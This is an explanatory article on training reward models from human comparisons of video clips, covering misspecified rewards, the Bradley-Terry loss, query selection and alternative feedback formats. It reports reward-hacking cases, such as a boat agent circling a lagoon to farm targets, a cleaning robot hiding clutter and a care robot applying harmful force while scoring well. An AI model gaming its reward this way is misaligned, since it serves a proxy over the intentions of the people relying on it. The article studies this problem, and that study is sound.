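# Human judgements of video clips as training data for reward models

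## What is a reward model, and why do people judge clips to train one?

A reward model is a learned function that estimates, as a number, how good a person would find a stretch of an AI system's behaviour. Engineers use that number to train the system to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. One way to build a reward model for a robot or a game-playing AI is to show people short videos of the system in action, usually two at a time, ask which is better, and fit the function to their answers. The idea dates from about 2011, and researchers first made it work with large neural networks in 2017.

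### A robot clears a table

Suppose a robot arm has to clear a table. The robot is the *agent*, the AI system whose behaviour people will judge. Many times a second it receives an *observation* (camera images, the angles of its joints) and issues an *action* (a command to its motors). The rule that determines each action is its *policy*, which in current systems is usually a neural network. One attempt at clearing the table produces a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of observations and actions. A *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the two seconds in which the gripper closes on a wine glass. A *clip* is a segment shown to a person as video, and the person who judges it is a *rater*.

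A *reward function* assigns a number r(o, a) to each observation o and the action a that follows it. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The robot makes an attempt, a program adds up the rewards along the trajectory, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to larger totals. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, describes a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

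Adding up the rewards in a run can give very different runs the same score. Suppose the table robot earns 1 point for each plate that reaches the sink and loses 5 for each plate it breaks. If it delivers eight plates and breaks one, it scores 8 − 5 = 3. It also scores 3 if it delivers three plates without breaking any and then stops. The algorithm treats these runs as equally good, though the owners of the plates would certainly prefer one to the other.

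### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Somebody has to supply the reward function, and writing one by hand means expressing a goal as a formula over things that sensors can measure. If the goal is a tidy room, the formula might penalise visible clutter. Dharna and colleagues point out that a robot could then score well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

The best-known real case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers had assumed the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong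 way round the course.

DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat to explain a problem with *shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the bonus is "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each situation has a fixed value and the agent receives only the change in that value, so a loop back to the starting point earns no bonus overall. The targets in the lagoon did not meet this condition, because they gave a reward again on every lap.

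Even experts often write rewards that fail to encode the task. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a toy problem. An agent moves about a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many of 200 time steps as possible without hunger. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The rewards written by 53% of the experts failed to encode the task. For example, if the agent gets as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty, its best plan is to stand at the water and drink. Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to grade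 each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm sums the grades over time.

Better tools have not eliminated these problems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise the reward code, and also checks the rewards supplied with the benchmarks. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the available reward for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, and raters judged all 9 unnatural. This evidence is thin because there were only two raters, both of them authors. Stronger evidence comes from two policies that the researchers scripted themselves. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place, yet both score about as well as the learned policies.

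### Recognising what one cannot specify or show

Instead of writing a formula for the reward, a person can demonstrate the task. The agent then either copies the actions (*imitation learning*) or works out a reward function that would explain them (*inverse reinforcement learning*). This may work for clearing a table, if the person can steer the robot's arm well enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes that it fails for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Most people can tell whether a six-legged robot is walking or falling over, though few could steer it through a good gait.

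Judging a clip is much easier than writing a reward because a rater only has to assess what the robot did, whereas someone writing a reward has to anticipate everything it might do, including things nobody has thought of. The rater doesn't need a formula for "gently" to see that setting a glass down upright is better than dropping it in the sink. If the robot sweeps the plates into a drawer, she can mark it down, provided that the camera shows the drawer. Judging a task also takes less skill than doing it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), cites an experiment in which people trained an agent by giving it feedback and also performed the task themselves. The agent ended up better at the task than its trainers.

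Reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of the agent's experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. Instead, people judge a small sample, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their judgements and then scores everything else. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

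### Where the method came from

An early motive for learning from human judgements came from swarms of small robots. A designer wants the swarm as a whole to form a pattern, but she can neither specify what reward each robot should earn for its part nor take a robot's place to demonstrate. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, proposed a loop in which the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm fits an estimate of policy quality to the rankings, and the robot uses the estimate to search for its next candidate. The simple estimate described a demonstration by the share of time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, and gave each state a weight. The expert could provide only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings.

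Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, then tried to use fewer rankings by choosing the next candidate based on how much ranking it was likely to help. They reported competent policies after a couple of dozen rankings on two test problems, an underpowered car that must get up a hill and a model of cancer treatment.

The expert in this scheme had to watch whole runs. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used shorter ones. In a *trajectory preference query*, an expert sees two short runs that begin in the same state and chooses the one more like the target behaviour. Most of the runs lasted ten time steps, but runs of a simulated bicycle lasted 300, which is only a few seconds of riding. Their model assumed that the expert could make mistakes, and would make more of them when the two runs were hard to tell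 apart. A program that knew the target policy answered the queries in place of a person, so the results support the algorithm but don't show whether people could supply such answers.

Christiano and colleagues built on both lines of work in 2017. They kept the loop and the short runs, replaced the simple weights with deep neural networks, and had paid contractors compare clips of one to two seconds from tasks that ranged from simulated robots to Atari games. The two clips no longer had to begin in the same state, so the researchers did not have to reset the environment, but the comparisons were harder to interpret. Because the clips were short, the experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier ones on whole runs, but less than ten times as much human time.

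### Three things a label can depart from

A rater's answer to a query becomes a *label*, and the reward model learns only from labels. Three terms from economics and psychology help describe what may be wrong with them.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they prefer, as opposed to what they choose when the outcome is real. Someone who ticks "salad" in a canteen survey is stating a preference, but they make a choice when they pick their lunch.

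*Hypothetical bias* is a systematic difference between people's answers about an imagined situation and their choices in the real one. For example, people might tell a pollster they would give a charity twenty pounds, but give ten on average when a collector comes to the door.

A *framing effect* is a change in people's answers caused by how a question or its options are presented, when the underlying facts stay the same. For example, a shopper might reject mince labelled "25% fat" but buy identical mince labelled "75% lean".

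A query about the table robot might show the arm lifting a wine glass slowly in clip A and in half the time in clip B. The rater thinks B is better.

A rater who prefers clip B may still press the key for A because she is tired or has mixed up left and right. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

Suppose instead that she presses B, as she meant to, but the gripper squeezed the glass almost to breaking point. Nothing in the picture shows this, and she would have picked A if she had known. The label records her opinion correctly, but it differs from *what she would think with full information*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a more severe case. A simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, although at one point it pressed on the arm with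 more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. In that family of tasks, raters' judgements of whether the robot had succeeded correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.78 for simulated manipulation tasks such as pressing a button. The paper suggests this is because contact force is hard to see. That hypothesis fits the pattern, though the benchmark score is itself an imperfect standard.

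Finally, suppose the rater sees force readings that show the forces are harmless, and she still prefers B. She is watching a screen, and the glasses belong to someone else. If the arm were swinging past a child's chair in her own kitchen, she might well want the slow robot. Her label would then differ from *what she would choose if the behaviour were real*. When many people's labels differ from their real choices in the same direction, this is hypothetical bias.

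The three problems need different fixes. Asking more raters averages out accidental clicks, but it won't correct errors that arise because none of them can see how much force the gripper applies. Adding a force display solves that problem, but judging a clip on a screen still differs from making a choice in a real kitchen. Real choices aren't fully reliable either, since the kitchen's owner may be in a hurry and know less about the gripper than a well-briefed rater.

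The framing of the question can also affect the answer. Suppose a rater is asked which of two clips is better and, on another day, which is worse. If she names the same clip both times, either at least one label misreports her opinion or she had no settled opinion until the question prompted one. The second possibility is more troublesome because there is then no definite opinion for the reward model to learn.

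### Where people judge behaviour today

Recent work of this kind is mostly in robotics and simulated control. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses prior knowledge to try to make preference-based learning for robots more efficient. Two other papers use preferences to correct or tune a reward formula instead of replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a hand-written reward and trains a policy on it. It then collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and corrects the reward only where it was too high. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) first derives the terms of the reward from the designer's objectives, then uses preference queries to narrow down their weights.

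Human labels remain scarce, however. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe preference annotations over robot trajectories as limited, and they build the comparisons for their reward model without asking people for more labels.

Chatbot developers also train reward models on comparisons, and far more people know the method in that form. Their raters compare two written answers to the same request, and they read the same words a user would receive. A clip is only a partial record of an event that took place somewhere else, or of a simulation in which nothing could break. A rater of text can be fooled, for instance by a confident falsehood, but she does not have to guess from a picture how hard a gripper squeezed. Researchers can therefore only infer whether findings about raters of text also hold for raters of clips.

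## How do comparisons between clips become a reward?

Christiano and colleagues turned comparisons into a reward by assuming a rule that links a reward function to the answers a rater would give. They then looked for the reward function that makes the rater's actual answers most likely. Most later systems keep this rule, though they have changed how the agent learns and which clips people see.

### Acting, asking and fitting

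Three processes run at the same time. The first trains the agent's policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The second takes pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a rater. The third fits the reward model to the answers collected so far and passes the updated model back to the agent. None of them waits for the others, so the agent keeps training while the rater decides, and the rater sees new kinds of behaviour as the agent improves.

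The reward changes while the policy is learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose *policy gradient* methods, which learn from the agent's latest attempts and cope fairly well with a changing reward. They also asked for most of the comparisons early. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy with random settings, and after that the rate of comparisons roughly halved each time the training time doubled.

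### What a click becomes

The rater can answer left, right, tie, or can't tell. For the first three, the program stores the two clips and a pair of weights, μ(A) and μ(B), that add up to 1. The weights are 1 and 0 if she picks clip A, 0 and 1 if she picks clip B, and ½ and ½ for a tie. If she can't tell, the program discards the comparison, so the reward model learns nothing from it.

These weights cannot show how strongly the rater prefers a clip. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) allowed any value between 0 and 1 in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, though they tested this with a simulated rater.

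The reward model gives a number to every step of a segment. Write R(A) for the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The assumed rule, known as the *Bradley-Terry model* after a statistics paper of 1952, is that a rater picks clip A with probability

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the table robot lifts a wine glass slowly in clip A, for a total reward of 2, and quickly in clip B, for a total reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so P(A) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. The rater should pick the slow lift about three times in four. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the totals. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

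Comparisons of clips of equal length can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before they trained the policy.

To fit the reward model, they minimised the *cross-entropy loss*, which is large when the rule gave a low probability to what the rater actually chose:

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A) + μ(B) ln P(B)]

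The loss is summed over all the stored comparisons. If the rater picks the slow lift, this comparison adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. If she picks the fast lift, it adds −ln 0.27 = 1.31. A tie adds the average of the two, 0.81. Ties are still informative, because the training algorithm can reduce this to 0.69 by making the two clips' totals equal.

The rater judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward for every step. A 1.5-second clip of a simulated robot contains between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the task, and a single label doesn't show which of them determined the rater's choice. Training on many labels can reveal this. For example, if the rater keeps preferring the other clip when a glass tips over, whatever else happens, the reward model that best fits the labels will give low rewards to the steps where the glass tips.

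Adding up the rewards for each step also assumes that people don't care when something happens within a clip. A glass that falls in the first half-second counts the same as one that falls in the last. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that one could give later steps less weight, or learn the weights from people's answers.

### One mistaken click

The Bradley-Terry rule allows for some inconsistency. When two clips' total rewards differ by 1, a rater picks the clip with the lower total 27% of the time. This probability falls toward zero as the difference grows, and is about 0.000045 at a difference of 10. But real people sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer is.

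If a rater mistakenly clicks the worse clip in a pair whose predicted rewards differ by 10, the loss for that comparison is −ln 0.000045, or about 10. A correct click on the same pair adds almost nothing to the loss, so one mistake can outweigh many correct answers, and the training algorithm can reduce the loss by shrinking a difference that was right.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which limits this loss. Half of those random answers pick the worse clip, so the probability of a wrong click never falls below 5%. With a gap of 10, that probability is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.000045, which is still about 0.05, and the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.

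| Gap between the totals | Loss from a click on the worse clip, plain rule | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 3.0 |

Under the plain rule, the loss from a mistaken judgement keeps growing with the gap. With the adjustment, it levels off at about 3, so once the gap is large, shrinking it to fit the mistake barely reduces the loss.

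Suppose raters prefer an upright glass to a smashed one 19 times in 20. Under the plain rule, the best fit to these answers is a reward gap of ln 19, about 2.9, which makes a smashed glass look only moderately bad. Under the adjusted rule, the one dissenting answer in 20 is put down to random clicking, so the gap can be as large as other comparisons require.

Wrong labels can do a lot of damage. *Residual Reward Models* includes a test with deliberately corrupted labels on a simulated button-pressing task. An existing method succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, and in about 2% when 15% were wrong. *Residual Reward Models* adds a learned correction to a reward that exists before training, and with a simple hand-written one as the starting point the success rates were 99% and 46%. (Ten percent wrong is twice as many errors as 10% random.)

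The 10% figure is a guess applied equally to every rater and every pair of clips, and it accounts only for accidental clicks.

### Choosing which clips to show

Since human answers are scarce, it seems sensible to use them on pairs whose outcome the reward model can't yet predict. Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models. Each learned from a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. For each model, they held back about 37% of the data to check for memorising. The agent's reward was the average of the three models' rescaled outputs.

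The three models' predictions should differ most on pairs that the labels don't settle. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winner, and showed the rater the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models put the chance that clip A wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is a good candidate. If all three put it at 0.5, the program skips the pair because the predictions don't vary.

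Christiano and colleagues compared their rule for choosing pairs with choosing them at random, and found that the rule made performance worse on some tasks. Raters' mistakes can't explain this result, because a program generated the answers used in the comparison. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and said that it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of the information they provide.

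### What the labels achieved in 2017

To measure success, the researchers took tasks that already had a score, hid the score from the agent and checked how well it scored after learning from comparisons alone. They had to remove other clues too, so they blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They also stopped the simulator from ending a run when a robot fell over, since the agent could learn from the early ending alone that falling is bad. Finally, they dropped the penalty for large motor forces from the robots' scores, because a person watching a clip can't see those forces.

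The benchmark was a set of synthetic labels, which a program produced by picking the clip with the higher score. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, and each experiment with human labels required between half an hour and five hours of their time.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match an agent trained directly on the true score, though training was less stable. On most tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. Human labels did significantly better on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to move to the right. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this apparently helped it learn. The hand-written score also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

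Atari games were harder. From 5,500 human labels, the agent learned a good deal on most of the seven games, often about as much as it learned from 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, a game of hopping between coloured blocks, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

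These comparisons between people and programs are suggestive at best. Each result with human labels came from a single run, while the other results were averages of three or five runs, and an author supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks.

The method is meant for tasks that have no score, and the researchers tried three. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 queries, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 queries to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background interfered with this. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and the evidence consists of videos, so these cases show that the method can teach new behaviour but not how reliably an outsider could use it.

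Human labels were already cheap enough to be practical. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

### How long a clip, and when to ask

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using synthetic labels, to see which mattered. In one test on the robot tasks, they compared single frames instead of clips. A single frame doesn't show whether a leaning robot is falling or recovering, and the agent did much worse. They concluded that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result.

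Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand what they were looking at, so very short clips saved little effort. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that range, which were 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. This choice was a compromise between information and labour, and it does not show whether two seconds are enough to judge a task such as clearing a table.

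They also tested whether exact scores would work better than comparisons, by training the reward model on the true total reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

Collecting all the labels at the start worked badly. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Early clips come from a poor player, so they show many missed balls and few well-played points. A reward model fitted to them captures only part of the goal, and when the agent gets good at that part, it reaches situations that no rater has judged. If people keep answering queries during training, they see these long rallies and can rate them lower.

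### Fewer labels after 2017

Policy gradient methods need many interactions with the environment because they largely discard old experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead uses an *off-policy* algorithm, which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them after each update to the model.

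An untrained robot twitches at random, which gives raters little basis for preferring one clip to another. In PEBBLE, the robot therefore first explores without human input, earning a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited. The first clips that raters compare then show a wider range of behaviour.

With these changes, Hopper learned a backflip from 50 queries, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. A simulated walker learned to use both legs from another 200. The benchmark's own reward had produced a walker that got the maximum score using only one leg. Each clip lasted one second, and no experiment took more than an hour of human time. The drop from 900 queries to 50 for a backflip is large, but the authors were again the raters, and the two results can't be compared exactly from videos.

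Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries, this time with a program as the rater. They tried random choice, disagreement within the ensemble, and a preference for pairs that the reward model rates close to 50:50. On the four-legged robot, the other two methods both beat random choice. On two simpler robots, they did not improve on it.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offered an explanation for such disappointing results. They ran PEBBLE on a toy problem in which a point has to cross a square to reach a goal, and plotted where the queried segments came from. Both random choice and disagreement mostly selected segments from places that the current policy no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent in the places it was now visiting.

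Hu and colleagues addressed this by drawing queries at random from only the latest trajectories. They also used a single reward model instead of an ensemble, made the agent practise more on recent experience, and cut each labelled pair into shorter pairs to get more training data. They tested this combination on six locomotion and three manipulation tasks, with a program supplying all the labels. It learned more from the same number of labels than PEBBLE did with disagreement queries. Performance fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store of old experience.

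This can't explain why disagreement queries sometimes hurt performance in 2017. As Hu and colleagues note, methods that learn only from the agent's latest attempts also take their queries from those attempts, so they don't have the problem. It arose when PEBBLE and its successors began to reuse old experience. The Pong experiment still supports a similar conclusion, because its reward model was also poor in the situations the agent had come to visit.

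Asking about recent behaviour isn't possible when all the clips come from a fixed set of recordings. For this case, *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the pairs that matter most for finding the best policy. The method trains several *value functions*, which estimate the total reward to expect from a situation onwards, and looks for pairs where these estimates conflict about the difference between the two trajectories. Suppose one value function gives trajectory A 8 points and B 5, while another gives A 3 and B 5. They rank the pair in opposite orders, so an answer would help to decide between them. If the second instead gives A 3 and B 0, its scores are lower but it also puts A ahead by 3 points, so there is no need to ask. *OPRIDE* reports good results with as few as ten queries on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks.

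In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) direct queries at the features of a task that a person's earlier teaching left unclear. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard method of choosing queries when there were few queries. Each query also comes with an explanation of what to pay attention to, which may make the answers more relevant but could also influence them.

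### How many labels people give now

Few of these reductions in the number of labels were measured with human raters. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most research on preference learning in robotics replaces the human rater with a known reward function because real labels cost too much. The function doesn't get tired and has all the information that determines the score, so the number of labels needed from it may be a poor guide to the number needed from a person.

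The number of labels is also only a rough measure of effort, because some questions take longer to answer. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) converts the number of queries into minutes, using the measured average time for each kind of query. Each preference took longer to give than the simpler labels in a competing method, but after 20 minutes of feedback, preferences had produced considerably better agents.

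In a recent experiment in *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers provided 400 labels by comparing clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with 20 queries per 10,000 training steps. The method already had a simple reward for moving the hand towards the object, and it learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE with the same number of labels. However, the interface displayed each segment's total reward above the clip as a "soft reference". The volunteers could have followed these numbers, so the result doesn't show how well 400 judgements would work if people had only the video.

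Earlier work typically used up to 500 labels on a standard set of simulated walking and hopping tasks, and up to 10,000 on Meta-World. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used far fewer on a real robot arm. A person compared 5 pairs of clips for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer.

A program then labelled another 2,000 pairs for the banana and 3,000 for the drawer. It first used a neural network trained on videos of everyday human activity to turn each clip into a list of numbers. If one clip in a new pair resembled the clip the person preferred, and the other resembled the clip she rejected, the program labelled the new pair in the same way. It based each label on the new pair's resemblance to every labelled pair, and dropped the least certain labels.

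The robot lifted the banana in 8 attempts out of 10 and opened the drawer in 7. With the human labels alone, it succeeded in 5 out of 10 on each task. These differences could easily be due to chance. The simulated tests are stronger evidence because each task was run five times. On four Meta-World tasks, the extra labels raised the average success rate from 31% to 68%. Most of the starting labels in the simulated tests were synthetic, but Luu and colleagues used human labels for one hopping task because labels based on the score didn't work even in large numbers.

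Because the person now does very little of the work, each of her answers matters more. If she presses the wrong key in one of every five comparisons, the reward model may repeat those errors on every new pair that resembles a mislabelled one.

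## What else can viewers be asked to do besides choose?

A choice between two clips shows which one the rater prefers, but not how much better it is, which moment led her to choose it, or why. It also doesn't show whether she thinks both clips are terrible. Researchers have tried several other kinds of answer, most of which provide one of these missing details.

| Format | What the rater does | What the learner receives | What it adds to a choice |
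|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives one clip a score, such as 7 out of 10 | A number for the whole clip | Whether a clip is good or bad on its own |
| Strength of preference | States how much better one clip is | A target for the gap between two clips | The size of the difference |
| Ranking | Puts several clips in order | A comparison for every pair in the list | Many comparisons from one answer |
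| Reward sketch | Draws a curve of progress over the video | A value for every frame | How well things are going at each moment |
| Event marks | Clicks on moments of progress or failure | Comparisons between moments of one recording | Which moments mattered |
| Written reason | Chooses a clip and explains why | A choice, plus features or moments to reward | Why she chose it |

### Ratings, strength and rankings

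Viewers can also rate clips one at a time. In the user study in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 people gave about 14 ratings a minute on average, but only 8.7 pairwise preferences. The difference was largest for a simulated running robot called Cheetah, where a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the paired clips looked so alike. However, each preference covers two clips, so people judged more clips per minute when choosing (about 17) than when rating (about 14).

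*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings to train a reward model, adjusting it to make its predicted rewards for a clip add up to the clip's rating. The loss is the square of the difference, so if the rating is 7 and the predicted rewards add up to 5, the loss is 4.

Raters can also say how strongly they prefer a clip, and the cross-entropy loss used for ordinary choices can take these answers. If a rater gives clip A a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, the loss is smallest when the model gives A an 80% chance of winning, which means a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, between the clips. A weight of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. The test by Cao and colleagues was simulated, so it doesn't show whether people can set such weights sensibly.

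A ranking of four clips contains six pairwise comparisons. If a rater prefers one group of five clips to another group of five, a program can treat this as 25 comparisons, though some of them may be wrong.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a user study in which participants gave feedback for 21 minutes with a groupwise tool and 21 minutes with a pairwise one. Policies trained on the groupwise feedback earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pairwise feedback, though participants found the pairwise tool easier to use. The groupwise tool did better in seven of ten sessions, but it would do at least that well by chance about 17% of the time, with even odds in each session. The groupwise tool also let participants browse the robot's behaviour and find their own comparisons, so grouping may not explain all of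 the difference.

### Drawing a curve over the clip

In *reward sketching*, viewers rate every frame of a video without being asked about each one separately. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues used it to train a real robot arm to lift and stack objects.

The rater sees a video above an empty graph. As she moves the cursor from left to right, the video advances, and she draws a line showing how close the robot is to finishing the task. The scale runs from 0 to 1, with a green zone at the top for frames in which the robot has achieved the goal. If the robot has to put a glass in a rack, she might draw 0.3 as the gripper reaches the glass, 0.6 as it lifts the glass, and 0.9 once the glass is in the rack. If the robot drops the glass, the line falls. One person can label hundreds of frames a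 minute.

Cabi and colleagues didn't train the network to reproduce the curve. They found that annotators largely agreed on which moments in a video were better than others, but were often inconsistent about the overall scale. The network therefore has to satisfy two looser conditions:

- If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another frame of the same video, the network's reward must be at least 0.1 higher too.
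- If the curve is above 0.85, the frame counts as a success and its reward must be at least 0.9. If the curve is below 0.85, the reward must be at most 0.7.

Suppose the network gives 0.45 to the frame where the gripper reaches the glass and 0.50 to the frame where it lifts the glass. The annotator's curve rises by 0.3 between these frames, so the rewards should differ by at least 0.1. They differ by only 0.05, so the loss is the remaining 0.05. Violations of the success condition count ten times as much. The green zone matters here because it gives all annotators the same fixed point, however they draw the rest of the curve.

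For the lifting task, people sketched rewards for 894 attempts of up to 20 seconds each, or about five hours of video. The network then scored about 38,000 stored attempts, most of them recorded for other purposes, and the robot learned from them without further practice. It lifted a green block in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%, with ten starting positions for each test. When the researchers trained it only on recordings made for the task, it almost always failed.

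The first reward models for a task had flaws that let the robot earn high rewards for unwanted behaviour. The researchers had annotators sketch some of the episodes where this happened and retrained the reward model, usually two or three times per task. In a separate experiment, a robot learned within eight hours to insert a USB key in more than 80% of attempts. People sketched 100 demonstrations at the start and about 65 further attempts as the robot learned.

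These results show that sketching can work on real robots, but not how it compares with pairwise choice. Sketching also needs a task in which progress is visible from one moment to the next. Cabi and colleagues say it would be a poor fit for walking, because a walking robot keeps returning to the same pose, and for tasks in which speed matters.

### Marking the moments that matter

Producing a curve is demanding when a recording lasts five minutes and the task keeps changing. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) asked for isolated marks instead in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their agent operated in a simulated playroom, where a person asked it questions or gave it instructions, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters later browsed the recording and clicked on moments when the agent clearly made progress towards its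 current goal or clearly went wrong. For example, a rater might mark picking up the tissue roll as positive and dropping it as negative.

The DeepMind researchers asked raters to mark progress and mistakes because two sessions in the playroom could have different rooms, conversations and tasks. A rater would struggle to say whether a well-built tower in one session was better than a correct answer about the colour of a ball in another. The researchers could use these marks to compare moments within a session. If a rater marks progress between time 1 and time 2, the program records that she prefers the situation at time 2. If she marks a mistake, it records that she prefers the situation at time 1. It ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

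The reward model estimates a utility U, which measures how well the session has gone so far. The Bradley-Terry rule then applies to the utilities of two moments instead of the total rewards of two clips.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, much as in potential-based shaping. If U rises from 0.2 to 1.2 when the agent picks up the tissue roll, the reward is 1. Dropping the roll returns U to 0.2 and gives a reward of −1, so the two rewards add up to 0.

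Raters made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session. The researchers also created artificial mistakes for the reward model to learn from, for example by replacing the instruction in a recording with one from another session.

The agent had already learned to imitate people, and training it further on the new reward improved it. In live sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, about 93% of the rate for humans in the same role. In a separate test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent trained only by imitation. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions. However, the case against pairwise choice is based on the researchers' experience in the playroom, since they did not train an agent on pairwise choices for comparison.

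### Explaining a choice

Raters can use marks and sketches to show when good and bad behaviour occurs, but they may find it more natural to explain their choices in words. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a star while three people walked around it. They asked raters to imagine being those people and to consider both their comfort and how well the robot did its job.

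Forty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of videos. Half only chose between the videos, while the other half could also write down why. This gave 400 preferences for each condition. When people in the second group had a preference, they explained it 61% of the time.

The language model GPT-4 then converted each explanation into simple labels. The researchers gave it a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature the rater mentioned, GPT-4 labelled whether the rater thought the robot had behaved well and whether the feature's value was high or low. For example, it converted a comment that the robot kept further from people and moved more slowly into a high distance to people and a low speed, both positive.

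A program used these labels to search the preferred clip. If the rater liked the robot's distance from people, the program found the short stretch where that distance was greatest, and the training algorithm raised the reward there. If she disliked the speed, the program found the fastest stretch, and the algorithm lowered the reward there. Training also kept the usual loss for the choice between clips, so the preferred clip could still contain a stretch whose reward was lowered.

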